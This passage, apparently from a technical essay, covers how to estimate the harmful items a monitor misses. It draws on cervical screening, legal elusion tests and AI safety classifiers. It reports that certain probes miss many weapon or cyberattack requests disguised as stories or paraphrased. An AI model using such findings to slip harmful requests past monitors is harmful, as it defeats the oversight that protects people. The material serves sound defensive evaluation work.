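|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 4.3 | 26.7 | 86% |
| As Ringham and colleagues assume | 9 | 22 | 71% |
| As large as possible | 14 | 17 | 55% |

Even in the worst case, MRI finds more than half of the missed cancers because it is the better test. Two tests with the same miss rate could miss exactly the same cancers, and then the second would find nothing new. Running the same monitor twice comes close to this. The cost comparison assumed that the two tests' errors were unrelated, so a second test on cleared items caught 18 of the monitor's 20 misses. If their errors overlapped as much as possible, the second test would catch only 10 at the same cost.

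The simulation by Grimes and colleagues also assumes that errors are independent, even when the same test is repeated. With up to three rounds of cytology for women who keep testing negative, it predicts only 0.3 misses per 1,000 women. This figure comes from the chance that three independent tests all miss the same case. If some lesions rarely shed abnormal cells, the real number would be higher.

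The overlap is hard to measure because cases that both tests miss tend to stay hidden. The 9% figure comes from a trial in which both tests missed 3 of 33 cancers, which is very little data. In another trial that Ringham and colleagues cite, both tests missed 81 of 335 cancers, and those 81 also went unnoticed during the usual year of follow-up. The investigators learned of them only because they had planned a longer follow-up.

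### Where AI developers set the first threshold

Anthropic uses a cascade to stop its models from helping people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe an early version in which a small AI model read every exchange. They set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the safeguards. They could do this because a flag sent the exchange to a larger model instead of triggering a refusal. About 10% of traffic went to the larger model.

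The small model cost about a third as much to run as the larger one. Running the small model on every exchange and the larger one on the 10% that were escalated therefore cost about 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 times as much as using the larger model for everything. The first stage accounted for about 77% of that cost, so making it cheaper could save much more than escalating fewer exchanges.

The first stage of the production version is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal state as it writes and needs almost no extra computing power. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The whole system refused 0.05% of queries and used about an eighth of the computing power of the earlier version. Nearly all of that computing power goes to the second stage, so Anthropic could lower the probe's threshold to escalate twice as many exchanges and still use only about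 a quarter as much as the earlier version.

Cunningham and colleagues judged the systems mainly by how often red-teamers found a serious vulnerability, rather than by recall. Red-teamers found five in 569,000 attempts against the earlier version and one in 198,000 against the production version. The production version's rate is lower, but one discovery is too few to show that it is safer.

The researchers also found that the probe's scores correlated less with those of a separate AI classifier than two such classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's score with a classifier's worked better than averaging two classifiers' scores. The production system combines the probe's and classifier's scores only for exchanges that the probe escalates, so if the probe clears a harmful exchange, the classifier never checks it.

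The judges that Caldwell and colleagues tested accept or reject each action instead of scoring it, so an operator makes such a first stage stricter or more lenient by choosing a different model or showing it different information. The researchers recommend the open-weight model GLM-5.2 for saving money and Claude Opus 4.8 for avoiding misses. GLM-5.2 caught 87% of violations, flagged 13.3% of actions and cost $3.22 per 1,000 actions, while Claude Opus 4.8 caught 94%, flagged 18.8% and cost $4.20.

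In 1,000 actions, about 77 of them violations, the stricter judge would catch about 5 more violations and raise 55 more flags. Roughly ten extra reviews for each extra catch seems worthwhile if a single violation could disrupt a client's systems. However, violations are much more common here than harmful items are in the running example, and the researchers tested each judge only once.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses two thresholds to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends only the rest to a large language model. The language model therefore cannot overturn the probe's most confident flags, which avoids some of the losses that a second stage usually causes. But it also never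 receives the prompts the probe clears, so it cannot catch any misses among them.

When about 8% of prompts went to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the probe and Flash together made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. A cascade could also beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error measure strongly favoured avoiding false alarms, because it counted a one-point rise in false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a one-point rise in misses on one kind of attack.

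The probe's miss rate depended heavily on the kind of attack. On its own, the probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known methods of getting past safeguards, but 42.5% of those that another AI model had disguised as part of a story. Flash missed 8.7% of the first kind and 20.7% of the second. Sending the story prompts to Flash could therefore catch many that the probe missed, but only if the probe had scored them above the lower threshold.

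*D²-Monitor* (2026) instead decides what to escalate by counting how often a simple probe is close to undecided. It monitors diffusion language models, which produce text by refining a whole passage over many steps, and the probe scores the text at each step. If the count is high enough, a more complex probe examines the steps where the simple one was close to undecided. The count predicts when the simple probe will be wrong, so the system can escalate an item even if its final score looks clear. The system still won't escalate a harmful item that the simple probe confidently scores as harmless at every step.

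## Estimating how many harmful items were cleared

A cascade's records don't identify the harmful items that its first stage confidently clears, so an organisation that wants to know how many there are has to check some cleared items itself. The results are easy to misread because each checked item represents many unchecked ones.

### Verification bias and its correction

Medical researchers run into this problem, which statisticians call verification bias, when the definitive test is expensive or unpleasant. Doctors biopsy most patients with an abnormal scan but few with a normal one. A study that counts only the biopsied patients will therefore include most of the cancers the scan found and leave out most of those it missed, which makes recall look too high.

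Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased among the biopsied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among biopsied patients, the scan found 50 of the 55 cases, a recall of 91%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes developed, scales each group up to its full size. Of the 75 biopsied patients with abnormal scans, 50 had the disease, so about 67 of all 100 patients with abnormal scans would have it. Of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans, 5 had it, so about 50 of all 400 would. The corrected recall is 67 / (67 + 50), or 57%. The same correction lowers the false-positive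 rate from 42% to 9%.

The correction is right on average, but any single estimate depends heavily on chance. Each diseased patient found among the 40 counts as ten in the full group, so one patient out of 500 can move the estimate by ten points or more. If the biopsies had found two misses instead of five, the corrected recall would have been 77%. With one miss it would have been 87%, and with none 100%.

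To see how much this matters in a realistic study, Cronin and Vickers simulated 5,000 patients, 10% of them diseased. They measured the test by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and they set the true value at 0.750. They pretended that doctors had verified only 10% of the patients, mostly those with high scores, and applied the correction. Over 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the corrected estimates ran from 0.577, barely better than guessing, to 0.860, which is very good. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

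Verifying 60% of the patients narrowed the range to 0.713–0.786. But when Cronin and Vickers arranged the 60% so that it included almost nobody with a low score, the range widened again to 0.552–0.819. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many misses the checks find, so a large number of checks doesn't help if they find few misses.

The correction also assumes that checked negatives resemble unchecked ones. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analysed a prostate cancer study in which 221 men tested negative on all three screening tests. Only one of them had a biopsy, because separate software had spotted a lesion. Using his result to represent the other 220 would imply that either all of them had cancer or none did. Day and colleagues repeat the usual advice to verify a random share of the negatives.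 Random biopsies are a heavy burden on healthy men, but auditors can reread a random sample of cleared transcripts without harming anyone.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose reviewers check n randomly chosen cleared items and find nothing harmful. If a share p of the cleared items is harmful, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the organisation can say with 95% confidence that the false omission rate is below 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

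In the running example, 2,000 clean reviews put the limit at 0.15% of the 989,921 cleared items, or about 1,485 misses. If the monitor flagged 80 harmful items, its recall could be as low as 80 / 1,565, or 5%. The organisation should expect a clean result even if the cleared group contains 20 misses, because 2,000 random reviews will find none of them 96% of the time.

To show that the monitor catches at least half of the harmful items, reviewers would have to rule out more than 80 misses. That would take a sample of about 37,000 cleared items with no harmful ones among them. Even a monitor with 80% recall might fail this test, because the sample would include at least one of its 20 misses about half the time, and finding one would raise the upper limit on misses above 80.

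Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no audit can put a useful limit on misses with far fewer reviews unless it makes assumptions about where the misses are. They first prove that reviewing flagged items alone can never usefully limit the number of misses, because the flagged group can look the same however many harmful items the monitor cleared.

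The second result concerns audits that do open cleared items. Suppose an audit must rule out m or more misses among N cleared items, with at most a 5% chance of doing so wrongly, and must always pass a clean group, meaning one with no misses. It then has to review at least 0.95 × N/m cleared items on average when the group is clean. To see why, suppose m harmful items are hidden at random in a clean group. Until the audit opens one, it behaves exactly as it would if they weren't there, and the chance of opening one in T reviews is at most mT/N. This holds even if the audit chooses each item based on those already reviewed.

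To rule out more than 80 misses, this minimum is about 11,600 reviews. Simple random sampling needs about three times as many, so a better method could reduce the number of reviews, but not to the budgeted 2,000.

When harm is common, a small sample can establish a much higher minimum recall. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work through a case with 100,000 sentences, of which a filter selects 30,000 and excludes 70,000. If 300 random excluded sentences contain nothing relevant, the filter has missed at most 853, at 97.5% confidence. One relevant sentence among the 300 would raise that limit to 1,287. If 100 of 500 selected sentences are relevant, the filter has found at least 4,983. These 800 reviews therefore put recall at 85% or more. Recall is high because the limit of 853 misses is small compared with nearly 5,000 hits. In the running example, the limit is 1,485 misses against only 80 hits.

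These limits hold only if the reviewers are right. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who see no side effects in a trial to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them, and the same question applies here. If reviewers notice only half of the harmful items they read, 2,000 clean reviews count as only 1,000, and the limit doubles to about 2,970 misses. If they instead judge one harmless item in 1,000 to be harmful, a sample of 2,000 harmless items produces about two false finds, which scale up to an estimate of 990 misses even if the stream has only 20. A second reviewer should therefore check every find, which takes little time because there are so few.

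Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also require the organisation to settle on the monitor before anyone sees the results. A team should use the misses it finds to improve the monitor, but it then needs a fresh sample to certify the improved version.

### The elusion test in legal review

Lawyers already sample the documents they've ruled out, sometimes under a court's supervision. In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over "responsive" documents, meaning those the other side has properly requested. A party with millions of files uses search terms or a classifier to decide which ones its lawyers will read. In an elusion test, the party also reviews a random sample of the "null set", the documents it doesn't plan to hand over. The share of the sample that is responsive is called the elusion rate, which is another name for the false omission rate.

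Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a case in which the court held that such a test was reasonable and proportional. The party had to hand over any responsive documents in the sample, and the other side could use them to argue for a wider search.

According to a ruling on FindLaw, Deal Genius, a party in a patent dispute over portable neck fans, sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its null set and found two responsive ones. That is an elusion rate of 0.08%, which suggests about 490 responsive documents in the whole null set, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60 to 1,780.

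Whether that result is good depends on how many responsive documents the party had already found. If it had found 10,000, recall would be about 85% even at the upper limit. If it had found 500, recall could be as low as 22%. An elusion test can show that few responsive documents remain in the pile, but estimating recall also requires the number already found.

The sample size of 2,397 is close to a conventional one. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that 2,399 documents are enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, and that the field became fixated on this number. But 2% of Deal Genius's null set is about 11,800 documents. The actual uncertainty was smaller, because the 2-point margin is for a pile that is half responsive. Even so, a party could follow the convention and still know very little about its recall. *The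 eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes people who sell or promote review software for describing samples by their margin of error in a way that implies they know recall equally well.

The estimate also depends on which documents go into the null set. Sidley reports that the special master in the fan case, a lawyer appointed by the court to handle disputes over evidence, included documents that the search terms had found but reviewers had rejected. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example in which a party samples only the unread documents. Reviewers had marked 250,000 documents as responsive, and the sample suggested that another 80,000 were among the unread. That gives a recall of 76%, calculated as if every reviewer decision were correct. Responsive documents that reviewers read and wrongly rejected count as neither hits nor misses.

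The same gap can occur with a monitor. If reviewers in the running example read every flagged item and wrongly dismissed 8 of the 80 harmful ones, an audit of cleared items alone would miss those 8. A small sample of dismissed flags would be a good use of reviews, because harmful items would be about 40 times as common there as among the items the monitor cleared.

Legal teams also tend to keep reviewing until a sample shows that they have reached their target recall, then report that figure. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) show in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that this overstates recall. Suppose a team wants to find half of the relevant documents and tracks its progress with a random sample of 10 relevant ones. It stops as soon as it has found 5 of them and reports a recall of 50%. On average, it has found only about 45% of all the relevant documents, because the sample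 sometimes reaches 5 early by luck. An organisation that keeps lowering a monitor's threshold until its audit sample shows 90% recall will overstate its recall in the same way.

Lewis and colleagues fix this by estimating the stopping point itself. Their simpler rule sometimes makes the team keep reviewing until it reaches one more document from the sample, and a stricter version gives a guaranteed confidence level. They also found that a larger sample usually reduces the total amount of review, since a team with a small sample has to review far past its target to be sure it got there.

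### Measuring misses and catching them need different samples

Simple random sampling ignores the monitor's scores, which may indicate where the misses are. Suppose that 15 of the 20 misses in the running example are among the 9,899 cleared items nearest the threshold (1% of the cleared group), and that the other 5 are scattered among the remaining 980,022. Reviewers can sample these two parts, or strata, separately and add the two estimates.

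How should they split 2,000 reviews? If a stratum has N items, a share p of them harmful, and reviewers read n at random, they estimate its misses as N times the share they find. The variance of that estimate, a measure of how far it tends to stray, is about N²p(1 − p)/n. One more review reduces the variance by about N²p(1 − p)/n². As with the marginal rule for catching harm, the best split is the one where an extra review is worth the same in every stratum. That happens when n is proportional to

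N × √(p(1 − p)).

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. When harm is rare, the expression is close to √(items × misses). That is √(9,899 × 15), or about 385, for the stratum near the threshold, and √(980,022 × 5), or about 2,214, for the rest. The stratum near the threshold should therefore get 385 / (385 + 2,214) of the budget, or 296 reviews, and the rest should get 1,704.

A team that instead wants to catch as many misses as possible should spend nearly all of its audit budget near the threshold, where about 1 in 660 items is harmful, compared with 1 in 196,000 elsewhere.

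| Plan | Reviews near the threshold | Reviews elsewhere | Misses found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 20 | 1,980 | 0.04 | 99 |
| Best for measuring | 296 | 1,704 | 0.46 | 58 |
| Best for catching | 2,000 | 0 | 3.0 | No estimate for 99% of the cleared items |

The best plan for measuring puts 85% of the reviews on items away from the threshold, even though they contain a quarter of the misses. Each miss found among them represents about 575 misses, while each one found near the threshold represents about 33. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the items away from the threshold, so extra reviews help most there.

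Even the best plan gives a very imprecise estimate here. Its standard error of 58 is nearly three times the true total of 20, and about 63% of the time reviewers would find no misses and estimate zero. The plan also offers somewhat less protection against a large failure. If reviewers found no misses in the 1,704 items they checked away from the threshold, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of about 1,725 misses there. That is more than the upper bound of 1,485 for the whole cleared group if a simple random sample found no misses. An organisation that mainly fears a big cluster of misses in an unexpected place should spread its reviews evenly.

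If the same team does both jobs, it has to record how it chose each item. Suppose it reads 1,000 items near the threshold and finds one or two misses, as it should expect to. Treating those items as a random sample of the cleared group would give an estimate of about 1,500 misses instead of 20. The misses it finds can still count towards an estimate, but only with weights that reflect how likely each item was to be picked.

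### Letting machine readers choose what a person reads

Neyman allocation requires reviewers to know roughly where the misses are before they start looking. One way to find out is to have several AI models read everything and use their disagreements as a guide. Koomullil (2026) tried this in *Counting Under Disagreement*, using tax filings by American foundations and charities to estimate how much of their giving to universities was for research.

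The filings describe the purpose of each grant in a few words, such as "General support" or "Cancer research". A rule-based classifier and three language models (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini) classified all 121,070 different descriptions, which covered $126.4 billion, and three people classified a sample of 651. For the five years that Koomullil studied most closely, the four automated classifiers' totals for research ranged from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. Koomullil then used the human sample to estimate and correct for each classifier's errors. After this correction, eight sets of predictions, some of which combined classifiers, gave totals within $0.4 billion of one another.

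Koomullil applied Neyman allocation to individual descriptions to decide which one a person should read next. If a model gives a description a probability f of being about research, the chance that a person reads it is proportional to the amount of money it represents times √(f(1 − f)). People are therefore most likely to read descriptions that represent a lot of money and on which the machine readers disagree.

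Koomullil tested this by hiding the human labels and revealing them one at a time. With 100 labels, including those used to train the model of f, the typical error was 42% lower than when the chance of selection depended only on the money. The reduction shrank to between 9% and 36% when the labels came from one reader or the majority, rather than from the answers all three readers had agreed on after discussion.

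The method did badly when f was overconfident. Koomullil also tried probabilities based only on the pattern of agreement among the machine readers, with no human labels to correct them. Nearly all were close to 0 or 1, so the method, like other uncertainty rankings, seldom selected confident errors. When it did select one, that text's huge weight distorted the estimated total. With 100 labels, the typical error was $2.39 billion, compared with $1.31 billion for selection by money alone. Selecting half of the texts by money reduced the typical error to $1.41 billion.

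All three language models differed from the human answer on 3.8% of the sampled texts, compared with the 0.2% expected if their errors were independent. Agreement among monitors is therefore weak evidence that a cleared item is safe, and some reviews have to go to items on which all the monitors confidently agree.

Koomullil also tested what happens without such reviews. In one version, the system accepted confident machine labels as correct, and people sampled only what was left. At the looser of two settings, it accepted labels covering 98% of the money, with errors in 2.6% of that money. Yet the resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true total at most 8% of the time, because they ignored errors in the part that nobody sampled. An organisation does much the same thing when it publishes a miss rate without ever sampling its confident negatives.

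Two things limit how well these results apply here. First, research made up more than a tenth of the money, so 100 labels were enough to train a model. In the running example, 100 random reviews of cleared items would almost certainly include no misses to train on. Second, the people labeling the data disagreed about what counted as research. Depending on whose labels Koomullil used, the total ranged from $10.1 billion to $14.0 billion, a spread 2.7 times as wide as the confidence interval from sampling. Similarly, reviewing more items won't settle how much harm the monitor missed if reviewers can't agree on what counts as harmful.

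### Seeded test items

All these methods require many reviews because harmful items are rare among the many that the monitor cleared. An organisation can avoid these reviews by planting items that it already knows to be harmful and counting how many the monitor flags. If it plants 100 and the monitor flags 80, the 95% confidence interval for recall on such items is about 71% to 87%. Random sampling of cleared items took about 37,000 reviews to establish even a lower limit of 50% on recall.

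Planting harmful items saves audit effort because every planted item provides information about recall, while a random cleared item does so only in the rare case that it is harmful. Planted items are also the easiest way to notice that a monitor has suddenly got worse, for example after a software update.

Seeded tests measure the monitor's recall on planted items, which can differ from its recall on real ones. Suppose that 80 of the 100 harmful items in the running example are of a familiar kind and 20 are of an unfamiliar kind, and that the monitor flags 76 of the familiar items and 4 of the unfamiliar ones. Its overall recall is 80%. If the organisation knows only about the familiar kind and plants only that, it will measure a recall of 95%. Planting 10,000 items would reduce the sampling error to within half a percentage point, but the estimate would still be 15 points too high.

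Differences of this size occur in practice. Kramár and colleagues tested a Google DeepMind probe that missed far more of the cyberattack requests disguised as stories than of those that used known tricks. Testing it only on synthetic attacks that used known tricks would have made it look nearly perfect.

Making seeded items from real cases that the monitor flagged in the past reintroduces verification bias, because the monitor has already shown that it can catch those cases. They are tempting to use because they are the ones on file. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make the same point formally. Known positives can be used to certify recall only if they are a random sample of all the positives, and a sample from the flagged group doesn't qualify.

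They also analyse a more modest test, in which an organisation alters known positives in some fixed way, such as by paraphrasing them. If it picks one altered version of each of 300 random positives and the filter catches them all, it can say with 97.5% confidence that fewer than 1.3% of such versions would escape. The guarantee covers only that method of paraphrasing, so someone who rewrites harmful items in a different way may still get through every time.

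Seeded items can also test the reviewers. Suppose an organisation adds 40 harmful items to a batch of 2,000 cleared ones, and the reviewers catch 30 of the 40 but find nothing else. Their 2,000 clean reviews should count as only about 1,500, which raises the upper limit on misses from 1,485 to about 1,980. This correction is probably too small if the planted items are cruder than real ones or if the reviewers learn to recognise them. Still, a rough correction is better than assuming that reviewers notice everything, since people caught few of the commands Anthropic planted when they approved commands by hand.

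Because seeded items use little of the audit budget, it makes sense to use them often for known kinds of harm and to save random reviews of cleared items for finding unknown kinds. Besides informing the estimate, a confirmed miss from a random review can serve as the model for a new set of seeded items that are known to be hard for the monitor to detect.

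## Choosing which cleared items to re-read: the record of slide laboratories

Cervical screening laboratories have rechecked cleared slides for decades. Countries disagreed about how to choose the slides, so there is now a fair amount of evidence about which methods find missed abnormalities and how much reader time each takes. Laboratories grade abnormal cells as "atypical" (the mildest and least certain category), low-grade, or high-grade (the most likely to become cancer).

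### One negative slide in ten

US federal rules require laboratories to re-read at least 10% of the cases their cytologists call negative, and to do so before reporting the results. The sample has to be random but also include some cases from women with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. The cytologists should not know in advance which slides the laboratory will pick.

The rule is an awkward compromise between measuring misses and catching them. Including high-risk women makes misses easier to find, but the laboratory then has to weight the results to estimate its false omission rate.

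*Informatics applied to cytology* reports that US rules limit cytologists to 12.5 slides an hour, so a full reading takes about five minutes. Re-reading a tenth of the negatives therefore adds about half a minute of work per negative slide.

Re-reading is less useful than it could be because people overlook most of the abnormal slides they re-read. *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001) measured this in a 25,124-slide trial of AutoPap, a machine that scans slides for abnormal cells. People who re-read negative slides missed 73% of the abnormal ones, more than three times the miss rate of the first reading. AutoPap missed 34%. The human re-readers missed every slide with low-grade changes or worse, though there were very few of them. Human re-reading cut the overall miss rate by less than one percentage point, compared with 5.7 points for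 AutoPap.

Part of the reason is probably that the abnormal slides re-readers get are ones a careful reader has already missed. Re-readers also know that nearly every slide in the pile is normal.

Weak re-reading made laboratories' recall look much higher than it was. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, report that most American laboratories used re-reading to estimate their recall at well above 95%, while large blinded studies consistently found about 80%. They cite the AutoPap trial, where the catch rate was 30% when atypical cells counted as abnormal and 0% when only more serious changes did.

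Suppose 1,000 abnormal slides pass through a laboratory and the first readers find 800, a true recall of 80%. If colleagues re-read all the negatives and catch 30% of the 200 misses, the laboratory learns of 60 and calculates its recall as 800 / 860, or 93%. If they catch none, it calculates 100%.

### A minute for every negative slide

*Technological advances* (Castanon, 2020) describes rapid re-screening, the method British laboratories chose, in which a second reader spends about 60 seconds on every slide that the first reader called negative or inadequate. British authorities preferred it to re-reading 10% at normal speed because studies suggested that it was just as good at preventing misses. When the Welsh screening programme began in 1999, every laboratory in Wales and 96% of those in England used it. At least two laboratories also slipped in known positive slides to test the re-readers.

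*Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing* (Schenck, 2000) pooled 14 studies of rapid re-reading. Rapid re-reading found an abnormality in 0.18% of the slides and a high-grade one in 0.02%. It found 4.7 times as many abnormal slides, and 7.9 times as many high-grade ones, as fully re-reading a random 10% would have.

Rapidly re-reading 10,000 negative slides at a minute each takes 167 hours and finds about 18 abnormal slides, 2 of them high-grade. Only 8.8% of the slides that re-readers flagged were abnormal, so about 200 would need a full reading, which adds 16 hours. Fully re-reading 1,000 negative slides takes 80 hours and finds about 4 abnormal slides, with a high-grade one in roughly every fourth batch of 1,000. The rapid method takes a little over twice as long and finds nearly five times as many missed abnormal slides.

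These figures also imply that a rapid look at a slide takes about a fifth as long as a full re-read and is about 47% as likely to catch an abnormality, or 79% as likely to catch a high-grade one. The ratios are rough because they compare different laboratories, but it makes sense that a reviewer does not need five minutes to spot a slide full of badly abnormal cells. When the worst misses are also the most conspicuous, reviewers may do better to glance at many cleared items than to study a few.

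### A rapid look before the full reading

In rapid re-reading, as under the American rule, the re-reader sees only negative slides, so the laboratory can't tell how many abnormal slides that person overlooks. Some laboratories solved this by doing the quick look before anyone has read the slide in full.

Over 16 months, the laboratory at McGill University Health Center in Montreal gave 51,792 routine smears a quick look before the full reading, as Renshaw and colleagues (2009) describe. Readers spent 45 to 90 seconds on each slide and wrote "review" or "negative" on a worksheet, leaving no marks on the slide. A different person then read the slide in full without knowing the first verdict. If either reader thought it was abnormal, a pathologist decided. The laboratory skipped the quick look for smears from cancer clinics and other high-risk patients, because a pathologist read all of those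 anyway.

The quick look covers both abnormal and normal slides, so the abnormal slides it catches can serve as test items without anyone having to plant them. Suppose the two readings together find 1,000 confirmed abnormal slides. The full reading found 900, and only the quick look caught the other 100. The full reading's apparent miss rate is therefore 10%.

The quick look caught 650 of the 1,000, so its own recall is 65%. This is realistic, since Schenck, Ellison and Hanselaar (2003), in *Metaanalysis of the accuracy of rapid prescreening relative to full screening*, found an average of 64.9% across six studies. The laboratory multiplies the apparent miss rate by a correction factor of 100/65, or 1.54, which gives a corrected miss rate of 15.4% and a recall of 84.6% instead of 90%.

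The method is easier to understand from the abnormal slides that the quick look caught. The full reading missed 100 of those 650 slides, which is also 15.4%. If they are typical, the full reading missed the same share of all abnormal slides. But a slide with only a few faint abnormal cells is hard for both readers, so the 650 may not be typical, and the corrected recall is probably still somewhat too high.

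By this method, the McGill laboratory's recall was 85% in one eight-month period and 88% in the other. Individual readers' recall ranged from 64% to 100%. Some of that spread is chance, since one person read only 281 slides, perhaps nine of them abnormal.

The researchers also tested a sign of a poor reader that is easier to measure, the share of slides the reader calls abnormal. When the laboratory's recall was 85%, readers who flagged more slides tended to have higher recall, with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation fell to 0.28 when recall was 88%, and it disappeared in a group of readers whose combined recall was 95%. These figures are uncertain because each comparison included only 11 to 15 readers, but they suggest that a low flag rate can help identify poor readers and is of little use for ranking good ones.

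### Three methods on the same smears

The most direct comparison is *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review, and clinical* (Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues, 2008), which tested three methods in Goiânia, Brazil, on 6,135 smears from community clinics. Readers looked quickly at every smear before the full reading. After the full reading, they re-read a random 10% of the negatives and, separately, the negatives from women with clinical risk factors. The table gives times relative to the random re-read, which counts as 1.

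| Method | Misses found | Reader time | Misses found per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full re-read of a random 10% | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Full re-read of women with risk factors | 32 | 2 | 16 |
| Rapid look at every smear | 132 | 2 | 66 |

The rapid look raised the laboratory's recall from 71.3% to 92.2%, counting only the abnormal smears that somebody found. Neither of the other methods changed recall significantly. In a thesis on the same smears, *Efficiency of rapid prescreening, 10% random review and review based on clinical*, Tavares (2007) adds that the random re-read found no high-grade lesions.

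Better laboratories should expect a smaller gain from a rapid look before the full reading. In Goiânia, about a fifth of the abnormal smears were caught only by the rapid look, whereas in the six studies that Schenck and colleagues pooled, the figure was 2.8%. They judged this comparable to what rapid re-reading finds afterwards, so a rapid look probably finds about as many misses before the full reading as after it. The advantage of doing it first is that the laboratory also learns how good its readers are.

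### Letting an HPV test pick the slides

Re-reading the smears of women with risk factors found more misses per hour than re-reading at random, but clinical risk is a crude way to choose among cleared smears. Testing for high-risk types of human papillomavirus (HPV) is a better way, because the test can detect the virus even if nobody has seen an abnormal cell.

Depuydt, Arbyn and colleagues, in *Quality control for normal liquid-based cytology*, compared two ways of re-reading 1,717 slides that a Belgian laboratory had cleared. Over the next three years, biopsies found high-grade lesions in 17 of the women. Fully re-reading all the slides caught 4 of these cases. An HPV test picked out 234 slides, about a seventh of the total, which included those of all 17 women. Re-readers who knew that the virus was present caught 8 of the cases (the number in the paper's list of cases, though its abstract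 gives 7).

The test cut the number of slides to re-read about sevenfold without excluding any with a known lesion, but the running example requires a 400-fold cut.

On the other nine slides, the re-readers saw nothing abnormal even though they knew about the virus. The sampling brush may have missed the lesion, or the lesion may have shed too few cells to notice. More careful reading can't find a lesion that left no evidence on the slide, but a test for something else sometimes can. The HPV test's perfect score is less certain than it looks, because 29% of the women had no follow-up and some of them may have had lesions the test missed.

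Re-reading slides adds very little when an HPV test has already identified the women at risk, according to Narkcham, Mody and colleagues (2021). They examined 3,618 re-read smears from women who later had biopsies. Re-readers changed 530 of the 2,812 HPV-positive smears to abnormal, and biopsies found high-grade disease in 75 of those cases. Biopsies also found it in 191 cases where the slide still looked negative, so re-reading caught only 28% of the high-grade disease.

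Re-reading was most informative for women with HPV 16 or 18, the types behind most cervical cancers. Of those whose slides the re-readers called abnormal, 28.6% had high-grade disease, compared with 11.4% of those whose slides still looked negative. For the other high-risk types, the figures were 9.3% and 6.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. But guidelines recommend that all women with HPV 16 or 18 have a colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix, whatever the slide shows. Re-reading helped to sort patients mainly where the result would not change their care, so by the marginal rule it was worth little.

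American laboratories have nevertheless moved towards choosing slides from HPV-positive women for re-reading. CAP Today reports that an accreditation checklist now calls for laboratories to include HPV-positive cases in the 10% of negative cases they re-read, and that some laboratories re-read every negative slide from an HPV-positive woman.

England now uses the HPV test, previously the second scorer, as the monitor. NHS guidance describes a programme that tests for HPV first and reads slides only from women who test positive. If the slide looks normal, the woman is due for another test in 12 months, according to NHS Digital's *Data quality statement*. Castanon expects rapid re-reading may become obsolete in Wales too, since HPV testing leaves far fewer slides to read.

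### What re-readers should know about a slide

An HPV result can influence how a slide is re-read as well as which slides are chosen. In *HPV DNA Testing With Cytology Triage in Cervical Cancer Screening*, Richardson, El-Zein and colleagues (2015) had cytologists re-read 1,767 smears from studies in Canada, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Brazil. The re-readers knew the women's HPV status, which the original readers had not known.

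Re-readers who knew a slide's HPV result mostly changed diagnoses in the direction that result led them to expect. Among 261 HPV-positive slides from Canada, they changed 31 from negative to abnormal and 3 the other way. They changed none of the 271 HPV-negative slides. In Brazil, they changed 70 HPV-positive slides from negative to abnormal and 5 the other way. They also changed 60 HPV-negative slides from abnormal to negative and 20 the other way.

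This mostly added false alarms. When atypical cells counted as abnormal, the false-positive rate for high-grade disease rose from 13% to 25% in Canada and from 58% to 85% in Brazil. Recall hardly changed, except in Brazil, where it rose from 79% to 91% when only low-grade changes or worse counted as abnormal.

A laboratory that cares only about catching disease might accept that trade. But if it wants to measure how often its first readers miss something, it should hide why it chose a slide, because a re-reader who expects disease will report misses that never happened.

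### Working backwards from cancers

Another way to find misses is to wait until the disease appears and then re-read the cleared slides. US rules require this on a small scale. When a laboratory finds high-grade changes or cancer, it has to review any negative slides it still has from that woman's previous five years.

In *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports preceding the diagnoses of invasive cervical*, Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023) matched the records of 3,057,583 smears from across Poland with the national cancer registry. They found 613 negative smears from women who developed cervical cancer within 42 months, or about one in every 4,800 negatives. Re-reading a random 10% of the negatives would have included only about 61 of these smears, and the re-readers might not have recognised all of them.

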